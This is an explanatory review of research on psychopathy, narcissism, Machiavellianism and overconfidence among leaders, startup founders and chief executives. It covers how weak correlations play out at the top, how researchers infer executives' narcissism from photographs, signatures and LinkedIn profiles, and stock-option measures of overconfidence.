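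Psychopathic people become leaders slightly more often than others, which is odd if they do their jobs badly. The difference between coldness and impulsiveness may partly explain this. Most of the harmful effects that Roth and Klehe found were stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile form, than for primary psychopathy, the cold and fearless one. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, attributes the results mostly to secondary psychopathy. This fits the idea that companies pass over impulsive people for promotion but not cold, disciplined ones, though Roth and Klehe's data show only associations and do not follow anyone through promotions.

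They also found that the effects of psychopathy varied with age, time in the organization and level in the hierarchy, so an average across all employees may be wrong for senior executives.

### What a small correlation does at the top

A correlation of 0.07 explains less than 1% of the variation in attainment (how far people rise), but a slight advantage matters more when very few people reach the top. How much more can be calculated from the correlation between the trait and attainment, the share of people who reach the top, and the level at which a trait counts as extreme.

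Suppose that the correlation between the trait and attainment is 0.07, a plausible value for a link that researchers call weak, and that one person in 1,000 reaches the top. If attainment follows a bell curve, those people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in attainment. Their expected average on the trait is 0.07 × 3.37, or about 0.24 standard deviations above the mean.

Only 1% of the population scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the population's mean on the trait. Because the top group's mean is 0.24 standard deviations higher, the same score is only 2.09 above that group's own mean, and 1.8% of its members exceed it. Among 500 chief executives, about nine would score this high, compared with an expected five in a random sample of 500 people.

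| Correlation with attainment | Average of the top group, in standard deviations | Share of the top group above the population's top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.8% |
| 0.12 (narcissism and emergence, unadjusted) | 0.40 | 2.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 4.6% |
| 0.25 (extraversion and power) | 0.84 | 6.3% |

With a correlation of 0.20, extreme scorers would be four to five times as common at the top as in the population, but they would still make up less than 5% of those at the top. Making the top more exclusive changes this share less than one might expect. If only one person in 100,000 reached the top, a correlation of 0.07 would make 2.2% of them extreme scorers instead of 1.8%.

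The calculation assumes that the trait and attainment both follow bell curves, and that attainment rises by the same amount with each equal increase in the trait. Researchers have checked neither assumption at the extremes, and there are reasons to doubt both.

If moderate levels of a trait help a career and extreme levels wreck it, as the inverted U suggests, people in the top 1% of the trait will be less common among executives than the table implies. Executives' average score could still be higher, because it depends mostly on the many people with ordinary scores. However, most evidence for the inverted U concerns effectiveness, and ineffective people sometimes get promoted.

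The opposite error is also possible, since a trait can have a large effect in a small group while barely affecting the overall correlation. Suppose 1% of people are psychopaths, everyone else has no trace of the trait, and psychopaths are ten times as likely as others to reach a position held by one person in 1,000. Psychopaths would then hold about 9% of these positions, yet the correlation would be only 0.03. The real distribution of psychopathy lies between this all-or-nothing case and a bell curve. Babiak's managers, most of whom scored close to zero while eight reached the research threshold, looked more like the all-or-nothing case. Psychopaths could therefore be several times as common among chief executives as among the public even if the correlation is weak.

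### Who was in the samples

Very few of these studies include chief executives, who would provide the best evidence. Undergraduates made up 12 of the 18 samples used to estimate the correlation between narcissism and leadership emergence, and the six samples of working adults gave a somewhat lower correlation (0.12 against 0.17, both adjusted). Leading four strangers through an exercise is a poor model for leading a company. A board that appoints an insider may have watched the candidate for ten years, long enough for a good first impression to wear off. Directors know an outside candidate only from a few interviews, so that candidate's situation is more like the student's.

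Most research on leadership effectiveness covers managers whom a supervisor or subordinate can rate. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* uses samples of 178 and 668 leader-subordinate pairs, in which the leaders reported their own psychopathic traits. Bosses decide most promotions below the top, but a chief executive answers to a board that meets a few times a year. A trait that a superior would punish in a department head might therefore not harm a chief executive's career.

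A sample of ordinary careers cannot contain many people at the top. If one person in 1,000 reaches it, the 457 participants in the larger of Anderson and colleagues' studies should include at most one. The participants had attended selective universities, which improves the odds, but most were in their thirties or early forties, and chief executives of large companies are usually older. The results therefore compare people who have little power with people who have a fair amount. Applying them to chief executives requires assuming that whatever helps someone become a department head helps equally at every later promotion.

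About 65% of the participants in both studies were women, and Landay and colleagues found almost no link between psychopathy and emerging as a leader among women. Anderson and colleagues did not find that disagreeableness worked differently for men, but their margin of error was too wide to rule out a difference as large as the one Landay and colleagues report.

These surveys include almost no people who choose to work for themselves. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace*, a 2025 paper with no new data, proposes that Machiavellians will prefer jobs with autonomy and little oversight. Few jobs offer more of either than running one's own company. In their larger study, however, Anderson and colleagues excluded anyone in an organization with fewer than five people, which removed freelancers and entrepreneurs whose companies were still that small.

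## Studies of startup founders

Founders don't need a superior to promote them, so dark traits could matter more in founding a company than in rising within one. Studies of this are hard to combine because they cover very different people. Burger, Kanbach and Kraus (2023), in *The role of narcissism in entrepreneurial activity*, reviewed 75 papers and found that researchers use the word "entrepreneur" for anyone from a student who hopes to start a business to a hired manager in a technology company.

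At least four groups need separating: people who intend to found a company, self-employed people, founders of growth companies, and founders of very large technology companies. Anyone can intend to start a company without asking for money or permission. A self-employed carpenter has to find customers but may never hire anyone. Founders of growth companies usually also have to persuade investors and employees, and founders of very large technology companies have usually done this for years.

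Most of the evidence comes from the groups and questions that are easier to study. Burger and colleagues trace the interest in founders' narcissism partly to scandals at companies such as Theranos and Uber, but they warn that definitive claims often rest on studies of students or very early-stage ventures. Of the 75 papers they reviewed, 11 focus on the intention to start a business and only six on narcissism and business performance.

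### People who intend to start a company

Hanson, Valentine and Shultz (2023), in *Bright or dark, vain or villainous?*, found that young adults who were more narcissistic or more Machiavellian had a stronger intention to start a business. They also measured "entrepreneurial fitness", which combines confidence in one's ability to do an entrepreneur's work with initiative, improvisation, resilience and grit. Narcissists scored higher on it and Machiavellians lower. But much of this measure is self-rated, so narcissists would probably score well whether or not they had the abilities.

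According to EIX, a website on entrepreneurship research, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted employees' intentions to start a venture even after researchers accounted for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

In *Individual differences in entrepreneurial tendencies*, López-Núñez, Esteban-Gonzalo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 591 adult workers in Spain, some of them self-employed. Five characteristics together accounted for 41% of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about entrepreneurial tendencies and abilities: being male, being self-employed, and being more open to experience, more conscientious and more narcissistic. Narcissism was the only dark trait among them, and its own contribution could be small. Many people who score high on the questionnaire will also never found a business.

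Extraversion, which explains why narcissists emerge as leaders, is not among the five characteristics. That could mean narcissism matters in its own right for entrepreneurial tendencies. However, the survey measured each Big Five trait with only two items, which may be too crude to separate narcissism from extraversion. It measured the dark traits with only twelve items in total. According to PsyPost's *Dark personality traits and self employment predict entrepreneurial tendencies*, psychopathy also correlated with entrepreneurial tendencies, though less than narcissism did. The paper's abstract may mention only narcissism because psychopathy adds little to a prediction that already includes narcissism, a similar trait.

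The overlap between these traits could also explain much of the disagreement between studies. Statistical models estimate a separate effect for each trait, and when traits are similar, small differences in the questionnaire or the sample can change which one appears to have the effect.

In *Dark Triad, Locus of Control and Affective Status Among Individuals*, Rapp-Ricciardi, Widh and colleagues (2018) compared applicants to the Chalmers School of Entrepreneurship in Gothenburg, Sweden, with psychology students at the University of Gothenburg. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the applicants were significantly less Machiavellian. They also believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives, and reported more negative emotion and less positive emotion.

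Applicants to a selective school might give flattering answers, but they would be unlikely to exaggerate their bad moods. The comparison group is a likelier problem, since psychology students may also differ from other students. Rapp-Ricciardi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mathieu and St-Jean in which entrepreneurship students were more narcissistic than students in other fields. The two results are compatible, because a person can want admiration without being especially calculating.

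Hanson and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Katrina Brownell, Jeffery McMullen and Ernest O'Boyle as evidence that the links between dark traits and the intention to start a business are more complex than earlier work had shown. In *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?*, written for general readers, Brownell describes a simple pattern in which all three dark triad traits attract people to entrepreneurship, but only narcissism is associated with better performance once they become entrepreneurs. She gives the direction of these links but not their size, and if the attraction is weak, the average founder would differ little from other people in these traits.

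Samples of the general population can avoid some of the problems with student samples. Researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands have taken this approach in *The Dark Tetrad in Entrepreneurship* (2026), which extends the question to sadism. *Dark Sides of Personality and Willingness to Lead* (Öztürk, 2025) documents a 2023 Tilburg survey that asked members of a Dutch research panel to respond to 28 statements about dark traits and asked about their ambitions to become entrepreneurs. A survey like this includes people who have never considered starting a business, but having the ambition to start one is still far from doing so.

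### Self-employed people with "smart and illicit" youths

People who run businesses seem to be somewhat less agreeable than others. Rapp-Ricciardi and colleagues cite meta-analyses by Zhao, Seibert and others that found this difference, but also found that agreeableness was unrelated both to the intention to start a business and to success in it. Something else must therefore explain the difference. Disagreeable people may act on their intentions more often, or get on badly with their bosses and leave. Being in charge could also make people less agreeable.

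*Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) used a US government survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were between 15 and 22. In 1980 the participants took an aptitude test and answered 20 questions about illicit activity: 17 about conduct such as shoplifting, assault, drug use and gambling, and three about trouble with the police. Levine and Rubinstein then looked at what the participants did for a living from age 25 onwards. Because the participants were tested before their careers began, their later work cannot explain their test results or answers.

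They treated self-employed people with incorporated businesses as entrepreneurs and other self-employed people as a separate group. Incorporating takes money and paperwork, but it protects owners from some of the losses if the business fails, so it is most useful for large or risky ventures. The unincorporated owners were often carpenters, truck drivers or mechanics. Few people moved between the two groups: about 85% of those who were incorporated at the end of a period of self-employment had also been incorporated at the start. Incorporation therefore mostly reflects the kind of business someone meant to run, and is only occasionally a result of success.

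| Measured in youth | Salaried workers | Unincorporated owners | Incorporated owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aptitude test, average percentile | 50.0 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Self-esteem, in standard deviations | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Illicit activity, in standard deviations | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Had taken something by force | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Had stolen something worth $50 or less | 21% | 23% | 26% |
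| Had been stopped by the police | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| Family income in 1979, in 2010 dollars | $57,894 | $58,246 | $71,384 |

Future owners of incorporated businesses were twice as likely as future salaried workers to have taken something by force, but 92% of the future owners had not. Overall, the future owners scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on illicit activity in their youth. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen incorporated owner would outscore a randomly chosen salaried worker about 56% of the time.

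Some of the difference arises because 72% of the incorporated owners were men, compared with 52% of the salaried workers. Even if only boys had ever taken anything by force, the larger share of men would raise the expected rate among incorporated owners only from 4% to about 5.5%, below the observed 8%. The same extreme assumption about police stops would raise the expected rate from 18% to about 25%, so sex could explain nearly all of that difference. When Levine and Rubinstein controlled for sex, race, age and family background, people who scored high on both aptitude and illicit activity were still more likely to own incorporated businesses.

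This effect is easy to exaggerate. Levine and Rubinstein give the example of someone at the 75th percentile for aptitude and a quarter of a standard deviation above average for illicit activity. That person's odds of running an incorporated business rather than having a salaried job are 6.6% higher than those of someone average on both. For someone a full standard deviation above average in illicit activity, the same formula gives a 29% increase. Incorporated owners made up about 1.5% of the survey's observations, so that increase would bring the figure to about 1.9%.

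The combination was also associated with larger increases in earnings when people started incorporated businesses, but with lower earnings among unincorporated owners. Future incorporated owners had already been unusually well paid as employees. Among white men with full-time jobs, they had earned about $28,000 a year more in salaried work than comparable men who never started such a business. This suggests that employers had not pushed them out for being difficult, though that may have happened to some of the unincorporated owners, who had done comparatively badly as employees.

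A high score for illicit activity is a poor measure of psychopathy. The index gives gambling as much weight as robbery, and a teenager who took drugs with friends need not have been callous. Using force is closer to psychopathy, since it involves a victim. Levine and Rubinstein argue that the index measures aggressive rule-breaking and not just a taste for risk, because scores had little relation to answers to a later question about risk. But the survey asked that question in 2006, 26 years after it asked about illicit activity, and people's attitudes to risk could have changed. The index also depends on what teenagers were willing to admit, and boastful ones may have admitted more.

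Even the incorporated owners mostly ran small businesses. When they first became full-time owners, their median number of employees was two, though the mean was 23. In a larger government survey, about 3% of incorporated owners were doctors and another 3% were lawyers. The findings therefore apply more to people who open a consultancy or a medical practice than to founders of technology companies.

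### Founders with venture capital

*The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) compared about 4,400 startup founders with about 6,000 successful employees in occupations that rarely produce founders. The founders were listed on Crunchbase, a directory of startups, and their companies had each raised more than $100,000 from venture capitalists. An algorithm used the founders' Twitter accounts to estimate their scores on 30 narrower traits within the Big Five.

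The founders differed from the employees on all 30 traits, and ten of the differences were large. The largest was in adventurousness, a preference for variety and starting new things. Founders were also less modest and more active. A computer model using only the personality estimates correctly identified 77% of founders and 88% of employees.

These figures do not mean that one can pick out founders by their personalities. In the occupations for which McCarthy and colleagues had data, an average of 2.5% of people were or had been founders. With the same accuracy in a group of 1,000 workers that included 25 founders, the model would correctly identify about 19 founders and wrongly label 117 other people as founders, so only about one in seven of its founder labels would be correct.

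The choice of employees may also make founders look more unusual than they are. McCarthy and colleagues drew the employees from 112 occupations in which fewer than 0.5% of people were founders, including cashiers, bacteriologists and internal auditors. This was a reasonable way to keep founders out of the comparison group, but the model may partly be distinguishing people in technology and business from people in other fields. A comparison with chief technology officers who had never founded a company would be more informative.

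Founders often use their Twitter accounts to promote their companies. An algorithm would find low modesty and high activity in excited tweets about a product launch, even if the founder who wrote them is reserved. The founders had also persuaded investors to back them, so the results may partly reflect which traits investors like.

Even accurate Big Five estimates provide only part of the evidence about dark traits, because they do not measure the Dark Factor directly. Some psychologists consider low agreeableness, which includes low modesty, the core of the dark traits. McCarthy and colleagues describe low modesty as liking to be the center of attention, which is close to a typical item on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. Founders who are immodest, energetic and fond of novelty resemble the outgoing side of grandiose narcissism. But confident people who enjoy attention and treat others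 well could have the same scores on these traits. Scores for sympathy and altruism would help show whether founders are callous, and scores for honesty whether they are manipulative.

The founders also differed greatly from one another. McCarthy and colleagues sorted them into six personality types, and the type they call Leaders had the highest altruism and sympathy. Founders can therefore appear immodest on average even if a sizeable group of them are unusually sympathetic.

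### Dark traits and a new company's performance

Dark traits could be common among people who start companies but rare among those who succeed. In *The Triad Divided*, Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger (2024) found that new ventures appeared to perform better when founders had moderate rather than high levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They had also expected a curved relationship for narcissism, but found that ventures with more narcissistic founders performed better. How founders shared knowledge partly explained the curved relationships, which makes sense in a small company, where a founder who hoards information can leave everyone else unable to do their work.

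Other research is less favorable to narcissists. Dolan (2021) describes a study which found that narcissism is associated with entrepreneurial intention but not business success. Burger and colleagues conclude from their review that narcissism helps at first and then becomes mostly harmful. Self-confidence makes it easier for a founder to keep going through slow progress and setbacks early on. If the effect does reverse, accurate studies of companies at different ages will have different results on whether narcissism helps.

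The way researchers measure performance could also produce a positive result. Narcissistic founders may rate their own companies as generously as narcissistic managers rate their own leadership. Cause and effect could run the other way too, since a founder whose company is thriving has more reason to feel important.

Failed companies also drop out of samples. Suppose psychopathic founders either ruin their companies within a year or do about as well as anyone else. A study of three-year-old companies would then find that psychopathy had no effect on performance, because the companies it had ruined would be gone. To avoid this error, researchers would have to test founders when they start their companies and include failed companies in the analysis.

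Most of this work also treats founders as if they worked alone. McCarthy and colleagues found that startups did better with larger founding teams whose members had different personalities. A company founded by a narcissistic salesman, who is chief executive, and two modest engineers may succeed because of the combination, but researchers who tested only the chief executive would credit narcissism.

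### Founders of billion-dollar companies

These samples provide little evidence about the founders of very large technology companies, because such founders are so rare. If one person in 100,000 founded a billion-dollar company, the survey that Levine and Rubinstein used would contain about 0.13 of them on average. McCarthy and colleagues' sample could include some, but they would hardly affect its results. Even if 22 of its 4,400 founders had built such a company and were a full standard deviation less modest than the rest, they would lower the sample's average modesty by only 0.005 standard deviations.

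Evidence on smaller companies allows an informed guess about the founders of giants. If luck and timing decide which startups become giants, their founders should resemble other startup founders. They would tend to be adventurous and immodest, probably somewhat more narcissistic than the public, and perhaps slightly more likely to have broken rules when young. If the founder's personality also affects the company's growth, the two groups will differ. Narcissism would be more common among founders of giants if it keeps improving performance, as Brownell and colleagues' results suggest, but less common if Burger and colleagues are right that it becomes harmful later.

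The guess is much weaker for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Both traits may attract people to entrepreneurship, but high levels of either seem to hurt a young company, and these effects could cancel out. It is also unclear whether what hurts a company with ten employees would hurt one with 10,000. A founder who treats people coldly has to face them every day in a small team, but can leave most of them to managers in a large company.

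Testing these guesses directly would take a very large study. If one venture-backed founder in 1,000 built a billion-dollar company, then to compare 100 such founders with the rest, researchers would have to test about 100,000 people when they started their companies and wait a decade or more. Testing the successful founders afterwards would be much quicker, but it would not show whether success had changed them.

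## Chief executives' narcissism inferred from public traces

Chief executives rarely take personality tests, so since 2007 management scholars have estimated individual executives' narcissism from the public record they leave in annual reports, press releases, interviews, pay disclosures and signed filings.

### Photographs, press releases and pay

The most widely used measure comes from Chatterjee and Hambrick's *It's All about Me* (2007), a study of 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries. The measure combines five indicators: the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, mentions in press releases, use of words such as "I" and "my" in interviews, and two comparisons of pay. Their *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011) explains how they scored most of these in a larger sample.

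A chief executive gets four points if his photograph in the annual report shows him alone and fills more than half a page, and three if it shows him alone but is smaller. He gets two points if he appears with other executives, and one if there is no photograph or no annual report beyond the required filing. The press release score is the number of times the company's releases name him, divided by the number of times they name its other top executives. For pay, Chatterjee and Hambrick divide his salary and bonus by those of the second-highest-paid executive, then do the same for stock, options and deferred income.

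They average each indicator over the chief executive's second and third years in the job, because the first year is often unusual. They convert each result to a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the sample average. The narcissism score is the average of the four standard scores, so someone who scores 1 for the photograph, 2 for press releases, 0 for cash pay and 1 for other pay has a narcissism score of 1.

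The index assumes that chief executives influence the indicators it uses. Consultants on corporate communications and executive pay told Chatterjee and Hambrick that chief executives do have considerable influence over them. Scores also seem to reflect the person more than the company. Chief executives who moved between companies had similar scores at both, while successive chief executives of the same company often had very different scores.

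The best evidence for the index comes from securities analysts who specialized in technology companies. They rated 40 of the chief executives for narcissism, and their ratings correlated 0.82 with the index. Even with only 40 people, the 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.90, which is very high agreement for this field. But the analysts may have been judging the same public image that the index measures. An executive whom the company features prominently and pays far more than anyone else looks self-important, even if the board and the marketing department made those decisions.

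The index could therefore partly measure power. A powerful chief executive will tend to have the largest photograph, the most mentions and the highest pay, and may be just as powerful at his next company. The index could also underestimate narcissism in founders. A founder who draws a token salary because he already owns much of the company would score very low on cash pay, however narcissistic he was.

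### Pronouns, signatures and LinkedIn profiles

Chatterjee and Hambrick dropped pronouns from the index in 2011 because they no longer correlated with the other indicators. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting, chief executives' interviews became more formulaic, particularly those with investors, and the executives referred to themselves less. Pronouns may never have been a good measure of narcissism. Carey and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of only 0.01 between people's use of personal pronouns and their narcissism scores.

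Chad Ham, an accounting professor, and his colleagues used the size of executives' signatures to infer narcissism. They took the signatures from notarized statements to the US securities regulator, which give every executive a similar space to sign in. They drew a rectangle around each signature and divided its area by the number of letters to adjust for name length (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2015). In an experiment with 63 undergraduates, those with larger signatures scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire. In WashU Olin Business School's *Study links CFO narcissism, poor accounting choices* (2018), Ham said that the work was not meant to promote signature size as a measure of narcissism, and that boards should not simply avoid executives with large signatures.

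The photograph and pay measures work poorly for executives below the chief executive. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) examines whether narcissistic chief executives hire similar colleagues, which required a measure for whole management teams. The researchers searched for the LinkedIn profiles of 14,115 executives and counted pictures of the executive, words in the "About" section, jobs, skills, and credentials such as awards and patents.

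Assistants or press officers might write these profiles, but Junge and colleagues found little sign of it. In a random sample of 50, only four had a picture showing the company's name, slogan or products. A more serious problem is that about 17% of the executives had no profile. Junge and colleagues scored them zero, reasoning that a narcissist would want one, so a chief executive who has no profile because he thinks LinkedIn is beneath him gets the same score as one who has none out of modesty.

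Researchers can also check these measures against the opinions of people who work for the chief executive. O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) did so in *See You in Court*, using ratings by employees of large technology companies.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee-Hambrick index and analysts' ratings | 0.82 | 40 |
| LinkedIn profile and index without pronouns | 0.62 | 147 |
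| LinkedIn profile and index with pronouns | 0.54 | 147 |
| Signature size and employees' ratings | 0.55 | 24 |
| "I" in letters to shareholders and employees' ratings | 0.27 | 25 |
| Signature size and LinkedIn profile | 0.21 | 147 |

These measures would agree more closely if they all measured narcissism well. Signature size and LinkedIn profiles share only about 4% of their variation. Signatures correlate much more strongly with employees' ratings, but that sample had only 24 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.78. LinkedIn profiles match the index better, though the correlation without pronouns falls from 0.62 to 0.51 when Junge and colleagues leave out executives who have no profile. Both the profiles and the index could also reflect a general taste for publicity, which many people have without feeling entitled or exploiting anyone.

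### What high scorers do

Chief executives who scored high on the original index changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' results were also more extreme and volatile, but on average no better or worse than those of other companies. *It's all about me* (2007) attributes this pattern to a preference for bold actions that attract attention, which lead to big wins or big losses.

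In their 2011 paper, Chatterjee and Hambrick asked what encourages narcissists to take these risks. They followed 152 chief executives of hardware and software companies and added up each company's yearly spending on research, capital projects and acquisitions. They also studied the premiums that 131 chief executives from a range of industries had paid over target companies' earlier share prices in major acquisitions. In general, chief executives took more risk after good results and less after bad ones. Highly narcissistic executives responded much less to results, but favorable press coverage and awards made them especially bold.

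The order of events makes this more convincing than a simple correlation. In the spending study, Chatterjee and Hambrick scored narcissism in a chief executive's second and third years and measured spending in later years, so the spending could not have caused the scores. The researchers could not test how narcissists respond to bad press, because fewer than 2% of the yearly ratings of press coverage were negative.

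Other research links chief executives' narcissism to many behaviors, some of them contradictory. Junge and colleagues review studies that link it to radical new products, aggressive tax avoidance and slow recovery from crises. One of these studies links narcissism to managerial fraud, but another links it to less corporate misconduct. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 420 studies of chief executives' characteristics and found that narcissism went with more socially responsible activity and more irresponsible activity. Chief executives who want applause and take risks to get it could do both.

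Some contradictions are harder to reconcile. O'Reilly and colleagues describe two studies of the financial crisis that began in 2007. In one, companies with narcissistic chief executives suffered more during the crisis but did better afterwards, while in the other they did worse afterwards. Several studies have linked narcissism to higher spending on research and development, but Wang, Li and Mu (2022), in *Study of CEO Narcissism and Corporate R&D Investment*, found the opposite at listed Chinese companies. They measured narcissism by signature size, but Chinese names are written in characters instead of letters, so this may not be quite the measure that Ham and his colleagues tested on American students.

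Ham and his colleagues also compared companies before and after they appointed a new chief financial officer. The companies' accounting became more aggressive when the new officer had a large signature. This rules out the possibility that their accounting had always been that aggressive, but a board that wanted more aggressive accounting might have chosen an officer who would provide it.

### Employees' ratings at 32 technology companies

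O'Reilly's team asked people inside the company instead of relying on public traces. In 2010 they contacted former students of three West Coast business schools who worked at 32 large American technology companies, and 250 of them rated their chief executive. The raters scored how accurately eight adjectives described the person on a scale from 1 to 7: arrogant, assertive, boastful, conceited, egotistical, self-centered, show-off and temperamental. Each company had about eight raters, who largely agreed with each other.

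Employees' ratings of their chief executive's narcissism correlated −0.83 with their ratings of the executive's agreeableness, so the two share about 69% of their variance. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is stronger than most studies find and that their measure may lean toward disagreeableness and anger. The correlation could reflect a halo effect, in which employees who dislike a bad-tempered boss rate that boss poorly on both traits.

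The ratings let researchers study whether narcissists earn more than their colleagues, which they cannot fairly do with the Chatterjee-Hambrick index because it includes relative pay. In *Narcissistic CEOs and Executive Compensation*, O'Reilly, Doerr and colleagues (2013) found that narcissism made no significant difference to the pay of chief executives who had started recently. Among long-serving chief executives, the more narcissistic ones earned more, out-earned their colleagues by a wider margin and held shares worth $512 million more. The researchers think narcissists gradually persuade boards to give them what they believe they deserve.

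The figure for shares needs care because a quarter of the 32 chief executives had founded their companies, and founders get most of their shares by starting the company rather than by negotiating with a board. O'Reilly and colleagues adjusted for whether someone was a founder, but the value of a founder's stake also depends on how much the company has grown. They also reduced one executive's holding in the analysis because it was large enough to distort the result. Cause and effect could also run the other way. American companies publish their top executives' pay, and employees who know that the boss earns far more than his deputies may call him self-centered for that reason.

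For the lawsuit study, the team counted the significant legal cases in each company's 2011 annual report. After adjusting for company size, industry segment and the chief executive's time in the job, they found about 65% more lawsuits for each extra point of narcissism. Cases also lasted five to seven months longer per point, depending on the statistical model. But the average case had been open for about 20 months, so some had probably begun before the employees gave their ratings. Working for a company with many legal disputes could have affected how they rated the chief executive.

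Experiments on people who are not chief executives partly address this problem. O'Reilly and colleagues asked online participants to imagine running a company, then told them how likely it was to be sued or to lose a case. Narcissistic participants paid less attention to these odds when deciding whether to settle, and were less willing to take expert advice. This is a plausible explanation for why narcissists would have longer lawsuits, although a real chief executive's lawyers and board can challenge such decisions.

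### Two meta-analyses of company performance

Two meta-analyses explain the contradictory findings differently. Kraft (2022) combined 68 studies in *The double‐edged sword of CEO narcissism* and concluded that narcissistic chief executives improve performance by encouraging innovation but damage it in other ways, and that these effects tend to cancel out. The damage outweighed the benefits where chief executives had a lot of discretion. If that is right, narcissism would matter more in a founder whom nobody can overrule than in a hired chief executive with a watchful board.

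Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová pooled 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended strongly on how researchers measured narcissism. The link between narcissism and company performance was often weak or even negative when chief executives described themselves, and slightly positive when other people rated them. Results from the Chatterjee-Hambrick index and signature size were mixed, and these measures may reflect something other than narcissism. In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, published by the Prague University of Economics and Business, Honsová said that researchers still lack an accessible, reliable way to measure the trait in top managers.

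Neither meta-analysis supports a simple claim that narcissistic chief executives are good or bad for a company's performance. Many of Kraft's 68 studies are probably among the other meta-analysis's 124, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The disagreement is over why the overall effect is unclear. Kraft's explanation holds only if the pooled studies measured roughly the same trait. If photographs, signatures and questionnaires measure different things, the innovation could come from chief executives who like publicity and the damage from different ones who are hostile to other people.

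### Why these scores cannot show that executives are unusual

Better measurement of this kind would still not show whether chief executives are more narcissistic than other people. Standard scores compare each chief executive with the rest of the sample, so the average is always zero. If every chief executive's pay doubled relative to that of the second-highest-paid executive, none of their standard scores for pay would change. Researchers also could not calculate the index for a sample of the public, because a nurse or a truck driver has no annual report, press releases or second-highest-paid subordinate.

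People who aren't executives also have signatures and LinkedIn profiles, but a fair comparison would be difficult. Both groups would have to sign the same form, and executives sign their names far more often than most people. Executives also tend to have had more jobs and more chances to win awards than a randomly chosen worker, so a long profile could reflect a long career rather than narcissism.

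Employees' ratings come a little closer to showing how narcissistic chief executives are, because they use a fixed scale. The 32 chief executives averaged 3.67 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, so employees did not generally see them as extreme narcissists. But there is no comparable figure for ordinary people rated by their colleagues. The online participants in O'Reilly's first experiment rated themselves on the same eight items, and people may rate themselves more favorably than they rate their boss.

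None of these studies gave chief executives and a sample of the public the same narcissism questionnaire. Research by Young and Pinsky, cited by O'Reilly and colleagues, did compare celebrities with the general population. It found that celebrities were more narcissistic, and reality television stars most of all. Some chief executives filled in questionnaires for the studies that Honsová and her colleagues pooled, and researchers could compare their answers with the public's if both groups answered the same items. These volunteers might not be typical, though, because narcissists may be more willing than others to answer questions about themselves, or less willing if they think a survey is not worth their time.

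## Overconfidence in executives' and founders' forecasts and investments

Researchers can check overconfidence more directly than narcissism by comparing what someone believed with what happened, but they need evidence of the belief from before the outcome. Commentators welcomed the merger of the internet company AOL with the media company Time Warner in 2000, then blamed its failure on hubris after the merged company wrote off $54 billion. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) point out that such cases are not systematic evidence that chief executives are overconfident. They instead examine what chief executives do with their personal wealth.

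### What an unexercised option may reveal

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. She usually has to wait up to four years before she can exercise all her options. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares now trade at $140, she makes $4 million by exercising 100,000 options and selling the shares. If she waits and the share price falls 29%, to $100, her options are worth nothing unless the price recovers before they expire. If the price rises to $180 instead, she makes $8 million by exercising them and selling then.

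An outside investor with the same option could sell it, or bet against the shares to offset the risk. Executives cannot sell their options, and their contracts forbid them to bet against the company. Their careers are also tied to the company, and they often own a lot of its stock. A risk-averse executive should therefore take the $4 million at some point and invest it elsewhere, even if she thinks the company has fairly good prospects. An executive who holds the option until it expires probably expects the shares to do very well.

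Malmendier and Tate's Longholder measure classifies chief executives as overconfident if they ever kept a stock option into its final year even though the share price at the start of that year was at least 40% above the exercise price. The 40% threshold comes from a model of a risk-averse executive with two thirds of his wealth in company stock. An executive who is less risk-averse, or who has more wealth outside the company, could reasonably wait longer to exercise.

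The measure identified about 20% of chief executives as overconfident in a sample from 1980 to 1994 and about 40% in later samples. Companies granted far more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to meet the definition, so the increase does not show that overconfidence doubled. Executives can meet the definition only if the share price rises, so the measure may miss overconfident chief executives whose companies do badly. When Malmendier and Tate applied the same definition to two databases that should have produced identical classifications, the correlation between the results was only 0.56.

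### Other reasons to hold an option

An executive might hold an option because she has inside information, such as knowledge of a promising product. She might want to signal confidence to investors, who could take a sale as bad news. She might also want to postpone tax, since exercising an ordinary executive option in the United States creates taxable income.

These explanations can be tested because they predict different behaviour in a chief executive's other decisions. If chief executives held options because they knew their companies would do well, investors would have little reason to react worse to their acquisitions than to those of other chief executives. If holding options worked as a signal to investors, it would raise the share price and make issuing new shares more attractive. Holding options to postpone tax has no obvious connection with how a company pays for its factories.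 Malmendier and Tate conclude that the alternatives either do not explain which chief executives hold options or do not predict the same company decisions as overconfidence does.

Low ability is harder to rule out, because a chief executive may misjudge when to exercise options. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2022) compared the option measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities and found that it was related to characteristics of both overconfident and less able people. Less able chief executives' investments also depended more on their companies' cash, which is one of the main effects that researchers attribute to overconfidence. Option holders still showed this effect after Kaplan and colleagues controlled for ability. The measure therefore seems to detect overconfidence in groups of executives, but it is a poor basis for judging individuals.

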